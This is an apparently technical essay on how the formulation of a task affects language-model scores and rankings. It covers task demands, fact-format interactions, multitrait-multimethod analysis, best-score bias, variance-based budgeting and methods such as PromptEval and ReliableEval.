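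The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction between competence and performance for language models. People can often correct a slip if they have more time, but a model always computes the same probabilities from the same text, so Katzir attributes its failures to its competence. Hu and Levy point out that worked examples or written reasoning can correct a model's errors, which weakens the claim that extra resources cannot help it. But their reply does not establish that direct measurement is the true measure of competence, since direct measurement and prompting both use the same model's probabilities, only after different texts. Direct measurement has a special justification for testing grammar because it matches what the model learned in training. No formulation is as well justified for testing whether a model can order the events in a news story.

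### Auxiliary task demands

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrow a related idea from developmental psychology. Auxiliary task demands are challenges in a test that are unrelated to the ability it is supposed to measure. Before they can talk, infants look at objects that someone names, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. Demands differ from difficulty in that larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, while turning the sums into word problems changes its demands.

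Demands can reverse a ranking even if there is only one ability. Suppose a model scores a point when it knows the answer and also copes with the format, and these are independent:

| Model | Knows the answer | Copes with the format | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| B | 80% | 95% | 76% |

A knows more, but B scores higher. A format without demands would put A ahead, 90% to 80%.

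Hu and Frank tested whether task demands hurt weaker models more, using 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For analogies and trick problems, they compared writing the answer with choosing between given answers. For word prediction and grammar, they compared prompts with direct probabilities. The performance gap between the more and less demanding versions shrank significantly with model size in every domain except trick problems. The Pythia models showed little change with size. In another experiment, they followed one model through training, and its abilities appeared earlier on the less demanding versions.

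These results explain changes in scores better than changes in ranking. A format that hurts the weaker model more only widens the gap, as in the news study by Suzgun and colleagues. The ranking can reverse only if the model with more knowledge is worse at handling the format, like model A in the table.

Hu and Frank acknowledge that their notion of a demand is informal. They treat choosing between answers as less demanding than writing one, but they also cite a study in which models did better at writing answers, perhaps because the wrong options in the choice format were deliberately tempting. An evaluator who calls whichever format gives the lower score "demanding" can defend the single-ability view against any result, so the evaluator needs evidence of the demand other than the scores.

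The kind of error a model makes can provide that evidence. The Gradient's *What Do LLMs Know About Linguistics?* describes an experiment in which GPT-NeoX, an older open model, labelled parts of speech. When the researchers shuffled the category names in the worked examples, performance fell sharply, but the model's wrong answers were often the category's original name. In those cases, it had recognised the part of speech and had only failed to use the new label.

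### One fact asked in six ways

The most direct evidence for the several-abilities view comes from Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*. A database that stores the capital of France once will return Paris however a user phrases the query. They tested whether language models work the same way, using six formats:

| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Completion | The capital city of France is |
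| Fill in the blank | The capital city of France is \_\_\_. |
| Open question | What is the capital city of France? |
| Multiple choice | The same question with four cities to choose from |
| Negative multiple choice | Which of two cities is *not* the capital of France? |
| Verification | Is it true or false that the capital is Paris? |

They used 230 facts of five kinds: capitals, official languages, the countries where landmarks are located, the cities where companies are headquartered and the instruments musicians play. For each kind of fact, they averaged over ten wordings per format so that no single wording could decide the result.

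Their first experiment followed OLMo 3 7B, an open model, through 105 checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. If the model stores each fact once for all formats, it should be able to use a fact in a format as soon as it has learned both the fact and the format. Let *E*(*f*, *t*) be the first checkpoint at which the model reliably retrieves fact *f* in format *t*, *E*(*f*, other) the first at which it does so in any other format, and *E*(*t*) the first at which it can use the format in general. A single store then predicts

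*E*(*f*, *t*) ≤ max(*E*(*f*, other), *E*(*t*))

For example, the model learned to handle multiple choice at about training step 99,000. If it could already answer "Paris" to the open question at step 90,000, it should pick Paris from a list by step 99,000. The prediction fails if the model first picks Paris from the list at step 300,000.

Elhelo and colleagues counted a fact as reliably retrieved when the probability of the right answer, adjusted for chance, averaged more than 0.6. A format counted as learned once the model retrieved a quarter of the facts in it. Of the 1,031 fact-format pairs that could test the prediction, 47.9% failed; the failure rate for the 32-billion-parameter version was 50.3%. Stricter and looser thresholds gave failure rates of 49% to 51% for the smaller model and 34% to 45% for the larger one.

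Facts carried over more often from writing than from multiple choice. When verification is excluded as a target, facts that the model could already write out appeared in another format on time in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the pair of formats. For facts that it could pick out in one of the multiple-choice formats, the range was only 3% to 42%. A single store could explain this asymmetry if memories vary in strength and a weak memory is enough to recognise an answer but not to write it. Elhelo and colleagues also note that recognition may require less knowledge.

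Differences in strength do not easily explain why the model sometimes wrote a fact but could not yet choose it from a list. Some of these failures may still come from auxiliary demands, since a model that retrieves only a quarter of the facts in a format has probably not finished learning to use that format.

### How much depends on the pairing of fact and format

Elhelo and colleagues also applied an additive model like the one for comparing language models, but with facts in place of models. If the model had a single store, the logarithm of the probability of a right answer should be a fact effect plus a format effect, with no interaction. In the final version of OLMo 3 7B, the variance divided as follows:

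| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Fact | 35% |
| Format | 3% |
| Interaction of fact and format | 23% |
| Differences between wordings | 39% |

The interaction between fact and format was statistically significant at every checkpoint and grew from 4% early in training. The model's overall performance on a fact still mattered more than this interaction.

Part of the 23% may come from the logarithmic scale. Suppose a harder format lowers the probability of a well-known fact from 0.98 to 0.88 and of a little-known fact from 0.50 to 0.12. On a scale of log odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), both fall by about 2, so a single strength per fact explains all four probabilities. But the logarithm of the probability falls by 0.11 for the well-known fact and 1.43 for the little-known one, and the additive model would count that difference as an interaction.

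A large interaction between facts and formats can also leave the ranking of models unchanged, because gains on some facts can cancel losses on others. The ranking changes only if the net effect differs between models. This experiment analysed each model separately, so it did not test for such a difference.

### Separate parameters for separate formats

A second set of experiments looked inside four other models, from the OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. For each pair of fact and format, Elhelo and colleagues trained a mask, which selects a small set of the network's neurons and attention heads (the parts that pass information between positions in the text). They then tested three properties of the selected set:

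- **Necessity:** switching the set off should make the model fail on that fact in that format.
- **Sufficiency:** the researchers replaced "France" in the question with meaningless letters, then copied in the set's activity from the intact question. This should restore the answer.
- **Specificity:** neither step should much affect the same fact in other formats, or other facts in the same format.

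The masks mostly passed the tests. For official languages in OLMo 2 7B, switching off the selected parts lowered accuracy on the target by 29% to 89%, depending on the format, while accuracy on everything else changed by at most 8%. Copying in the activity of the selected parts recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost to the meaningless letters. In Gemma 2 27B, switching off the selected parts lowered accuracy on the targets by 10% to 93% and changed other results by at most 2%.

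These results are evidence against the idea that a model holds a fact in one store and reads it through a different circuit for each format. If it did, switching off one of those circuits would harm every fact in that format, and switching off the store would harm the fact in every format, but the masks had neither effect.

However, the training penalised a mask for harming other formats, so the search tended to avoid parts that several formats share. The result shows that format-specific parts exist, but not that they contain everything the model knows about a fact. Where a target lost only 10% or 29% of its accuracy, much of the knowledge must have survived elsewhere. Elhelo and colleagues also say that other parameters may contribute and that they did not count how many sets encode each fact.

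The same masks help explain why chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, can make answers more robust. On questions about which country a landmark is in, switching off a format's own parts lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy by 20% to 72% when it answered directly, but only by 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Switching off the most damaging parts belonging to another format lowered accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers, but by 11% to 31% with reasoning. Apparently the model recalls the fact in other forms while it reasons. Models that reason at length might therefore depend less on the formulation, but this experiment did not compare rankings.

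The evidence covers simple facts with a subject, a relation and an object. The mask experiments used only facts that a model already retrieved well in every format. The largest model in either experiment had 32 billion parameters, far from the current frontier. Ordering the events in an article also differs from recalling a capital, because the answer depends on text in the prompt. Separate storage of facts therefore does not show that a model has separate abilities to reason about time.

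### Several abilities measured by several methods

Psychologists faced the same problem when testing people. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and comparing the correlations among all the scores. Tests of the same trait should correlate across methods if the scores reflect the traits. If the scores mostly reflect the methods, tests that share a method should correlate even when they measure different traits.

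One of their examples concerns attitudes toward fathers, bosses and peers. Measured by interview, attitudes toward father and boss had a correlation of 0.64, which could suggest a general attitude toward authority. But interview and checklist measures of attitude toward the boss had a correlation of −0.10. The 0.64 is therefore weak evidence of a general attitude toward authority, and is probably due largely to the use of interviews for both measurements.

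For language models, the traits could be ordering events and arithmetic, and the methods a letter answer and a written answer. Suppose an evaluator tests many models all four ways and finds these correlations, with each test's agreement with a repeat of itself in brackets:

| | Order, letter | Arithmetic, letter | Order, written | Arithmetic, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order, letter | (0.9) | | | |
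| Arithmetic, letter | 0.6 | (0.9) | | |
| Order, written | 0.5 | 0.2 | (0.9) | |
| Arithmetic, written | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | (0.9) |

Campbell and Fiske first ask whether two tests of the same trait agree at all, and here their agreement is 0.5. That should exceed the agreement between tests that share neither trait nor method, and it does, since that agreement is 0.2. It should also exceed the agreement between tests of different traits by the same method, but that agreement is higher, at 0.6. A further requirement, that the traits relate to one another in the same pattern under every method, can be checked only with at least three traits.

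If the influences are independent and add up, their sizes can also be read from the matrix. Tests that share neither an ability nor a format still correlate at 0.2, so 20% of the variance comes from something common to all the tests. Sharing an ability adds 0.3 to the correlation, and sharing a format adds 0.4. The remaining 10% of the variance is error. In this example, the models' ability to order events carries over between formats, but the format affects their ranking more than that ability does.

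An evaluator with only the two letter tests would see the 0.6 and might conclude that ordering and arithmetic are almost the same ability. An evaluator with only the two ordering tests would see the 0.5 but could not tell how much of that agreement was specific to ordering.

### The matrix applied to language models

Most studies that apply the matrix to language models do not concern abilities. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) and *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) apply it to personality questionnaires. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) uses it to classify measures such as sensitivity to paraphrase, and excludes logic, arithmetic and code from its framework.

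Desai, Truong and colleagues (*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, 2026) come closest to testing abilities. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, sharing a score format predicted similar rankings more strongly (coefficient 0.275) than sharing a concept did (0.138). Formats that used a language model as judge were the most distinct, while multiple choice and free answers scored by exact match were harder to tell apart. In tests of social bias, rankings for race and gender within one benchmark agreed more than rankings for the same target across benchmarks, much like the attitudes in the interviews.

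The comparison of score formats used different questions for each benchmark, so it does not isolate the effect of format. Desai and colleagues also did not control for general ability, which may explain why a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark ranked models about as similarly as two benchmarks of the same concept did. General ability may mostly reflect model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) argues that the factors extracted from benchmark scores often just track model size. The same doubt applies to the single factor that Zhang and colleagues found after equal training, because it rose with the computation used to train a model.

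A better matrix may not require new tests, because the letter and cloze scores that Lee and colleagues collected on eight benchmarks already follow the design Campbell and Fiske asked for. Correlations between different benchmarks in the same format would show whether rankings agree more when they share a format than when they share a benchmark.

### Two meanings of "misranked"

Campbell and Fiske give three possible explanations when two methods of measuring a trait disagree: neither method measures it well, one of them measures something else, or the trait is not a single thing. In the first two cases, a ranking can put models in the wrong order on a common ability. In the third, each ranking can be correct for its own formulation, and the mistake is to generalise from it to others.

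Of the two invented models from the start, A scored 80% on NLI and 54% on the timeline, and B scored 66% and 60%. On the single-ability view, one model is better at ordering events, and the interaction between model and formulation distorts the measurement. The evaluator should look for a format with fewer auxiliary demands, or average over several formats in the hope that their distortions cancel.

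On the several-abilities view, the interaction reflects a real difference in ability, with A better at judging statements and B better at writing timelines. An average can still be useful, but its weights have to come from the intended use. B has the higher average if timelines make up more than 70% of the work, and A does if they make up less.

The physicist Percy Bridgman went further and held that every way of measuring defines its own concept. On that view, a model's score on a timeline task would be no evidence of how well it orders events in any other form. Campbell and Fiske reply that a concept requires some agreement between methods, but not complete agreement. They add that whether something counts as trait or method depends on the tester's purpose. For example, writing valid JSON can be part of the ability one test measures and only a requirement of the answer format in another.

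When two formats rank models differently, removing a suspected obstacle can help show whether the formats measure different abilities or one of them mismeasures a shared ability. Demonstrations brought the letter and cloze rankings on ARC-Challenge close together, so at least one of the earlier rankings was a poor measure of an ability that both formats could show. On HellaSwag the rankings still differed. The two formats may draw on different abilities there, or the demonstrations may have left some other obstacle in place. Until further tests show which, it is safer to describe the leader in the letter format as "better at picking the labelled ending" than as "better at common sense".

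## Choosing between many formulations and many models

Every extra formulation requires answers that an evaluator could have used to test more items or more models. Hasegawa and colleagues conclude from TimeSET that researchers should test one model on several formulations to bring out its capability, or several models on one formulation to assess that formulation. An evaluator who wants to rank models has to test several models on several formulations.

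### Why a ranking needs the full grid

Suppose an evaluator tests model A only on NLI and model B only on the timeline. In the invented table where the order held, A scored 80% on NLI and B scored 50% on the timeline, so A seems to lead by 30 points. Its real lead is 10 points, and the other 20 come from the timeline being harder for both models. That difference cancels only if the evaluator tests both models on the same formulations. A ranking therefore requires a crossed design, in which every model is tested on every formulation.

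*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses such a design for small open models, with 500 examples for each combination of model, dataset and prompt variant. One of the five variants changes the answer format. The researchers exclude it when measuring how much accuracy varies with the prompt, because its ARC-Challenge scores partly reflected how their program handled the answers.

A crossed grid also helps to compare formulations. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, uses its grid to find both the best model over a set of prompts and the best prompt over a set of models. An experiment by Messing suggests that judging a formulation by one model can mislead. AI judges predicted which of two chatbot replies people preferred, either by giving ratings from 1 to 5 or by choosing between the replies. With one judge and one wording, choosing agreed with people slightly more often than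 ratings did (68.3% vs. 67.0%). Averaged over three judges and five wordings, ratings agreed more often (72.5% vs. 69.6%). The 1.3-point difference in the first comparison may be due to chance, but an evaluator who tried only one judge would have had no reason to prefer ratings.

### Best, typical and worst scores

The grid gives several scores for each model, and how to summarise them depends on what the summary is for. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the best score for someone building an application around one fixed prompt, who can search for a good one. They recommend the average for developers presenting a new model. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses quantiles instead. The 95% quantile is the score an expert prompt writer could reach, the median is typical performance, and the 5% quantile is what a user without that skill might get.

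The same reasoning applies to formulations. The best score is evidence of ability, the mean or median describes performance when nobody has chosen the formulation to suit the model, and a low quantile describes reliability. With only four formulations, a 5% quantile is meaningless, so the evaluator can report only the lowest score. If the formulations have different numbers of options, a mean also needs the adjustment for chance.

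The choice of summary can change the ranking. On a rhyming task, Mizrahi and colleagues found that Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first place by their best wording, at 0.74, but averaged only 0.17 and 0.15 over all wordings. The researchers also propose a combined score:

combined score = best × (1 − (best − average))

This gives Falcon 0.32 and Vicuna 0.30. A model that scored 0.60 under every wording would get 0.60 and rank above both, although its best score is lower than theirs.

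An evaluator can also summarise the results item by item. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) distinguishes the share of questions that a model gets right under every paraphrase, its average accuracy, and the share it gets right under at least one paraphrase. Two invented models with the same average show the difference over four formulations:

| Model | Right under all four | Average | Right under at least one |
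|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on the same 60% of items | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| A fresh 60% chance at every attempt | 13% | 60% | 97% |

The paper calls the last measure latent capability. It needs a correction for guessing on multiple-choice items, because a model that guesses at random among four options will get 68% of the items right at least once in four attempts.

### The best of several noisy scores

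A best score is too high on average even when every score that went into it is unbiased. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 70% under each of four formulations, and the evaluator tests each one on 250 different items. Each score has a standard deviation of 2.9 points, and the highest of the four is usually one that got lucky. For *K* equally good formulations with independent, normally distributed errors, the expected excess of the best score is:

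| Number of scores | Excess, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |

The four formulations in the example would therefore produce a best score of about 73%. Using the same items under every formulation reduces the excess, because the scores then tend to be too high or too low together. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the excess falls by half.

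The bias from keeping each model's highest score does not always cancel between models, even if the evaluator searches equally hard for each. It is largest for a model that does about equally well in four formats and almost zero for a model with one clearly superior format, because chance rarely affects which of that model's scores is highest. OLMES keeps the better of two scores, so it has a small bias of this kind.

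Messing used the same formula to estimate how much a developer could gain on Chatbot Arena by submitting 27 variants of a model and publishing only the best. At 3,464 votes per model, the expected gain is 10 rating points with human voters. It rises to 41 points if one AI judge with one wording replaces them, because more matches cannot average out the quirks of that judge and that wording. Averaging over three judges and five wordings lowers the gain to 7 points.

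An evaluator can avoid inflating the score by choosing the formulation on one set of items and reporting its score on another. With 500 items, the evaluator could use 200 to choose and 300 to report. Any luck that raised the chosen formulation's score on the first set does not carry over to the second, so the reported score is an unbiased estimate for that formulation. Mizrahi and colleagues likewise advise developers to check the best prompt on new samples.

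A search over many wordings can also require fairly few answers from the model. To find the best of about 175 wordings, Mizrahi and colleagues tested all of them on ten items, the top 100 on another ten, and the top ten on the rest. With 100 items, that takes 3,550 answers instead of 17,500. But the final score is still the highest of ten on the same items, so it keeps some upward bias.

An evaluator can choose the formulation with the highest lower confidence bound, which is the score minus an allowance for its uncertainty, instead of the one with the highest score. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changed when the testing budget was small, and that this rule made the choice more robust where scores varied a lot. The allowance can also change whether a model meets a required threshold. In *Measuring the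 Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026), a study of when small models are reliable enough for parts of an agent's work, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B scored above the threshold under their best of four wordings, but their lower bounds stayed below it. The paper argues against choosing a wording by its score at all, because this measures the evaluator's prompt search and not the model.

### A rule for dividing the items

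An evaluator who averages scores over formulations can use generalizability theory to decide how many to include. Psychologists developed this theory for tests with human raters. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains that the theory treats the items, judges and occasions of a test as a sample from all those the evaluator might have used. A G-study first estimates how much each source contributes to the variance of the scores. A D-study then uses those estimates to predict the error of other designs.

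The evaluator wants to know A's general advantage over B, but the measured lead also includes the difference in interactions and error from the items. If each interaction has variance *σ*<sub>I</sub>² and they are independent, the difference between two of them has variance 2*σ*<sub>I</sub>². Averaging over *F* formulations divides this by *F*. Likewise, if a single answer has variance *σ*<sub>item</sub>² and each model gives *N* answers in total, the items contribute 2*σ*<sub>item</sub>²/*N*. Adding the two parts gives

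variance of the measured lead = 2(*σ*<sub>I</sub>²/*F* + *σ*<sub>item</sub>²/*N*)

Suppose the interactions have a standard deviation of 4 points, or 0.04, and each answer has a variance of 0.25, which is the value for items that a model gets right half the time. With 1,000 items in one formulation, the variance is 2(0.0016 + 0.00025) = 0.0037, a standard deviation of 6.1 points. If the evaluator divides the same 1,000 items among four formulations, the variance is 2(0.0004 + 0.00025) = 0.0013, a standard deviation of 3.6 points. Other designs give these standard deviations, in points:

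| Formulations | 1,000 items in total | 10,000 items in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

Using four formulations instead of one reduces the error far more than using ten times as many items. If model A is 5 points better than model B on average, then with 1,000 items B will score higher 21% of the time under one formulation and 8% of the time under four.

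### How large the interaction is in practice

The assumed 4 points are close to an estimate for current agents. Messing reanalysed 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks for agents working in a command line, and found that the interaction between model and harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. One model's lead over another, measured with a single harness, therefore has a standard deviation of at least 5 points, however many tasks the benchmark has. The leaderboard's intervals reflect only the variation between reruns of the same tasks, and they do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Once Messing includes the variance from tasks and harnesses, the intervals overlap for all 16.

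The interactions can be much larger. In the MATRES table from Roccabruna and colleagues, switching from writing a label to answering questions in sequence changed the four models' scores by amounts ranging from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 28.7. Half the variance of these changes is a rough estimate of *σ*<sub>I</sub>², which puts *σ*<sub>I</sub> at about 12 points, including some sampling error. With interactions of that size, one model's lead over another under a single formulation would have a standard deviation of about 17 points.

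When formulations differ only in wording, it is often better to spend the budget on more items than on more wordings. In Messing's G-study of MMLU, items accounted for about 80% of the variance in estimated accuracy, and wording for only 2.7%. The resulting plan used all 200 available items before adding any wordings. At larger budgets, its error was roughly half that of a plan that used only one wording. Asking each question three times was a poor use of money at every budget.

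Messing also tried a fifth wording without the instruction to answer with a letter. Many replies were so long that they were cut off before giving an answer. Counting them as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%, so a change in the kind of reply can turn a minor source of error into the main one.

The balance also depends on the application. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) simulated eight ways of dividing a budget for surveys answered by language models. In nearly all settings, putting most of the budget into prompt variations gave the best chance of detecting a real effect.

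### When the rule can mislead

The rule assumes the formulations are a random sample from a wider set. In practice, evaluators pick a few they know. If these resemble one another, they reduce the error less than the same number of independent formulations would. For example, if each model's interactions with any two of the four formulations have a correlation of 0.5, the four reduce the error only as much as 1.6 independent ones would.

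An evaluator can instead treat the chosen formulations as the whole set of interest, as Lu and colleagues do with their evaluation contracts. The interaction term then drops out, and the standard deviation in the example is 2.2 points. But the evaluator can then draw conclusions only about an average over those four formulations, not about a fifth.

The items must also be independent, so in TimeSET *N* is closer to the number of articles than to the number of event pairs. Reusing items across formulations has a similar effect. If all four formulations use the same 250 items and a model's success on an item is the same in each, the standard deviation rises from 3.6 to 5.3 points. The best way to estimate a general lead is therefore to use fresh items for each formulation but the same ones for both models, so that differences in item difficulty cancel. Testing whether the formulation itself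 reverses the order still requires the same items in every formulation, as in TimeSET.

### When formulations differ in cost

The rule counts every item as equally expensive, but an article with seven events needs 126 prompts for NLI, 42 for pairwise questions, 21 for MRC and 1 for a timeline. Suppose an evaluator can afford 1,900 prompts per model. Let the interactions again have a standard deviation of 4 points, and a model's score on a single article one of 20 points. If each formulation gets the same number of fresh articles, the options are:

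| Formulations | Articles for each | Standard deviation of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| NLI only | 15 | 9.2 |
| Timeline only | 1,900 | 5.7 |
| MRC and timeline | 86 | 4.5 |
| Pairwise, MRC and timeline | 29 | 4.5 |
| All four | 10 | 5.3 |

Adding NLI makes the estimate worse because it takes two thirds of the prompts and leaves enough for too few articles. The evaluator can keep NLI and still do better by giving more articles to the formulations that need fewer prompts per article. The error is smallest when the number of articles for each formulation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts it needs per article. This allocation gives about 7 articles to NLI, 13 to pairwise questions, 18 to MRC and 82 to timelines, and lowers the standard deviation from 5.3 to 4.7 points.

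Using only short articles would also save money, especially under NLI, but it would make the timeline formulation look better than it is. Hasegawa and colleagues found that scores fell on longer articles, especially with formulations that ask for many orders at once.

Annotated articles are expensive too, and TimeSET has only 40 for testing. An evaluator will soon use them all, and any remaining budget then has to go into more formulations or wordings. Testing all 40 under all four formulations would take about 7,600 prompts per model.

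### More formulations or more models

An evaluator who wants to find a good model also has to decide how many candidates to test. Testing another model does not make the comparison between A and B more accurate, but the new model may be better than both. Suppose the general abilities of the available models have a standard deviation of 5 points, the evaluator can afford 12,000 answers, and the other figures are as before. The last column shows how far the top-ranked model is expected to exceed the average model in true ability:

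| Models | Formulations | Items per formulation | Expected advantage of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1,000 | 3.9 points |
| 12 | 1 | 1,000 | 6.2 points |
| 12 | 4 | 250 | 7.3 points |

Comparing three models thoroughly gives the worst result, because the best of three is usually not very good. Testing twelve models under one formulation gives a better result, even though the ranking is less accurate. The best design tests all twelve under four formulations with fewer items in each, so the evaluator can add formulations without dropping models. The extra effort goes mainly into writing the formulations and checking the programs that read the answers.

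The table assumes that the candidates are a random sample. Evaluators usually know which models are likely to be strong and test those first, so the twelfth candidate adds less than this calculation suggests.

### PromptEval

With many wordings, even one complete grid for one model is expensive. For 100 prompt templates and the roughly 14,000 questions of MMLU, it has 1.4 million cells. PromptEval, the method that Maia Polo and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates the score of every template from a small share of the cells. It works on one language model at a time:

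1. The evaluator chooses the templates, the questions and the number of answers to pay for.
2. A program picks the cells to test. It repeatedly takes one of the templates with the fewest tests so far and pairs it with one of the least-tested questions, so that no template or question is neglected.
3. The language model answers the questions in those cells, and each answer counts as right or wrong.
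4. The program fits an item-response model, a tool from educational testing. Each template *i* gets a number *θ*<sub>i</sub> for how well it works, and each question *j* gets a number *β*<sub>j</sub> for how hard it is. The probability of a right answer is 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*θ*<sub>i</sub> − *β*<sub>j</sub>)</sup>).
5. For each template, the program keeps the real results for the tested questions and fills the other cells with predicted probabilities. The average over all questions is the template's estimated score.
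6. The program sorts the estimated scores and reads off the median or any other quantile.

For example, a language model using a template with *θ* = 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with *β* = 0 and a 27% chance with *β* = 2. Suppose the model answers 20 of 100 questions under this template and gets 14 right. If the predictions for the other 80 average 0.65, the estimated score is (14 + 52)/100, or 66%. The 20 real answers alone would give 70%. The predictions improve the estimate because they are based partly on answers under other templates, which show how hard the untested questions are.

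The basic version learns *θ* separately for each template. Better versions predict it from features of the wording, such as its punctuation or a numerical summary of its meaning, so that results from one template improve the estimates for similar ones. On MMLU, Maia Polo and colleagues estimated the quantiles of scores across 100 templates using only as many answers as one to four ordinary single-template runs would produce, and they report accurate results with the equivalent of two runs. The median needed few answers but extreme quantiles needed more, so the method is weakest for the best and worst scores.

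They also ran 15 open models on MMLU with all 100 templates. Averaged over the 57 subjects, Llama-3-70B-Instruct was the best model whichever template they used. Within a single subject, however, most models' accuracy varied by about 10 points between their best and worst templates.

PromptEval is less suited to comparing whole formulations. Its formula assumes that questions keep the same order of difficulty under every template, which is plausible for two wordings of a question but doubtful for a yes/no statement and a timeline. Elhelo and colleagues found that the pairing of fact and format mattered much more than the format alone. PromptEval saves work by learning from a hundred similar templates, so an evaluator with four formulations has far less to gain.

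### Later methods

*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many random prompt variations are enough, without using an item-response model. The evaluator first sets a tolerance; the paper suggests an error of at most 1 point with at least 90% probability. The evaluator then tests a reference model that is cheap to run under 100 random variations, draws smaller samples from the results to find the smallest number of variations that meets the tolerance, and uses that number for every other model. In the paper's tests, the number needed for Llama-3.1-8B was also enough for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B.

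If a model's score has a standard deviation of 3 points across variations, an evaluator needs about 35 variations to keep the average within 1 point of its true value 95% of the time. No evaluator has 35 truly different formulations of event ordering, so this precision is realistic only when varying the wording.

ReliableEval works with any scoring rule, and its variations may include the output format, whereas Messing advises treating format as a separate factor. A fixed list of whole formulations, like the one Lu and colleagues use, is easier to defend than a sample, since nobody can say what the full population of formulations is or how likely each should be. None of these papers tests its method on formulations as different as NLI and a timeline, so the evaluator still has to run every model under every formulation.

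### Two procedures

An evaluator with a small budget who does not yet know the form in which the model will be used could proceed as follows:

1. Pick three formulations that ask for different kinds of answer and need few prompts per item.
2. Test every candidate on the same 300 items, 100 in each formulation. With the figures from the example, a lead has a standard deviation of about 5 points, so drop any model that trails the leader by more than 10.
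3. Spend the rest of the budget on fresh items for the remaining models. If a model's best formulation matters, choose it from the first round and report its score from this one.
4. Compare the average leads and the leads in each formulation. Treat models as tied if the average lead is less than twice its standard deviation, and decide between them on price or speed.

A leaderboard has to support comparisons that its operators cannot foresee, so it needs more preparation:

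1. Before any testing, publish the formulations, their weights in the average, several wordings for each, and the treatment of unreadable answers.
2. Run a pilot with about ten models under every formulation to estimate the two variances. Both numbers matter. With four formulations, the estimate of the interaction's standard deviation is typically off by about 40% if the pilot has two models, but only by about 14% if it has ten.
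3. Use the variance rule to choose the size of the grid. To bring the standard deviation of a lead down to 3 points in the example, the leaderboard needs four formulations with 5,000 items in total, or eight with 1,000.
4. Run every model on the full grid, including models that arrive later.
5. Publish the score for each formulation next to the average, with intervals that include the interaction, and declare ties.
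6. Repeat the pilot as models improve. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that items which the strongest models always get right carry no information about their order, so a formulation that once separated the leaders may need harder items.
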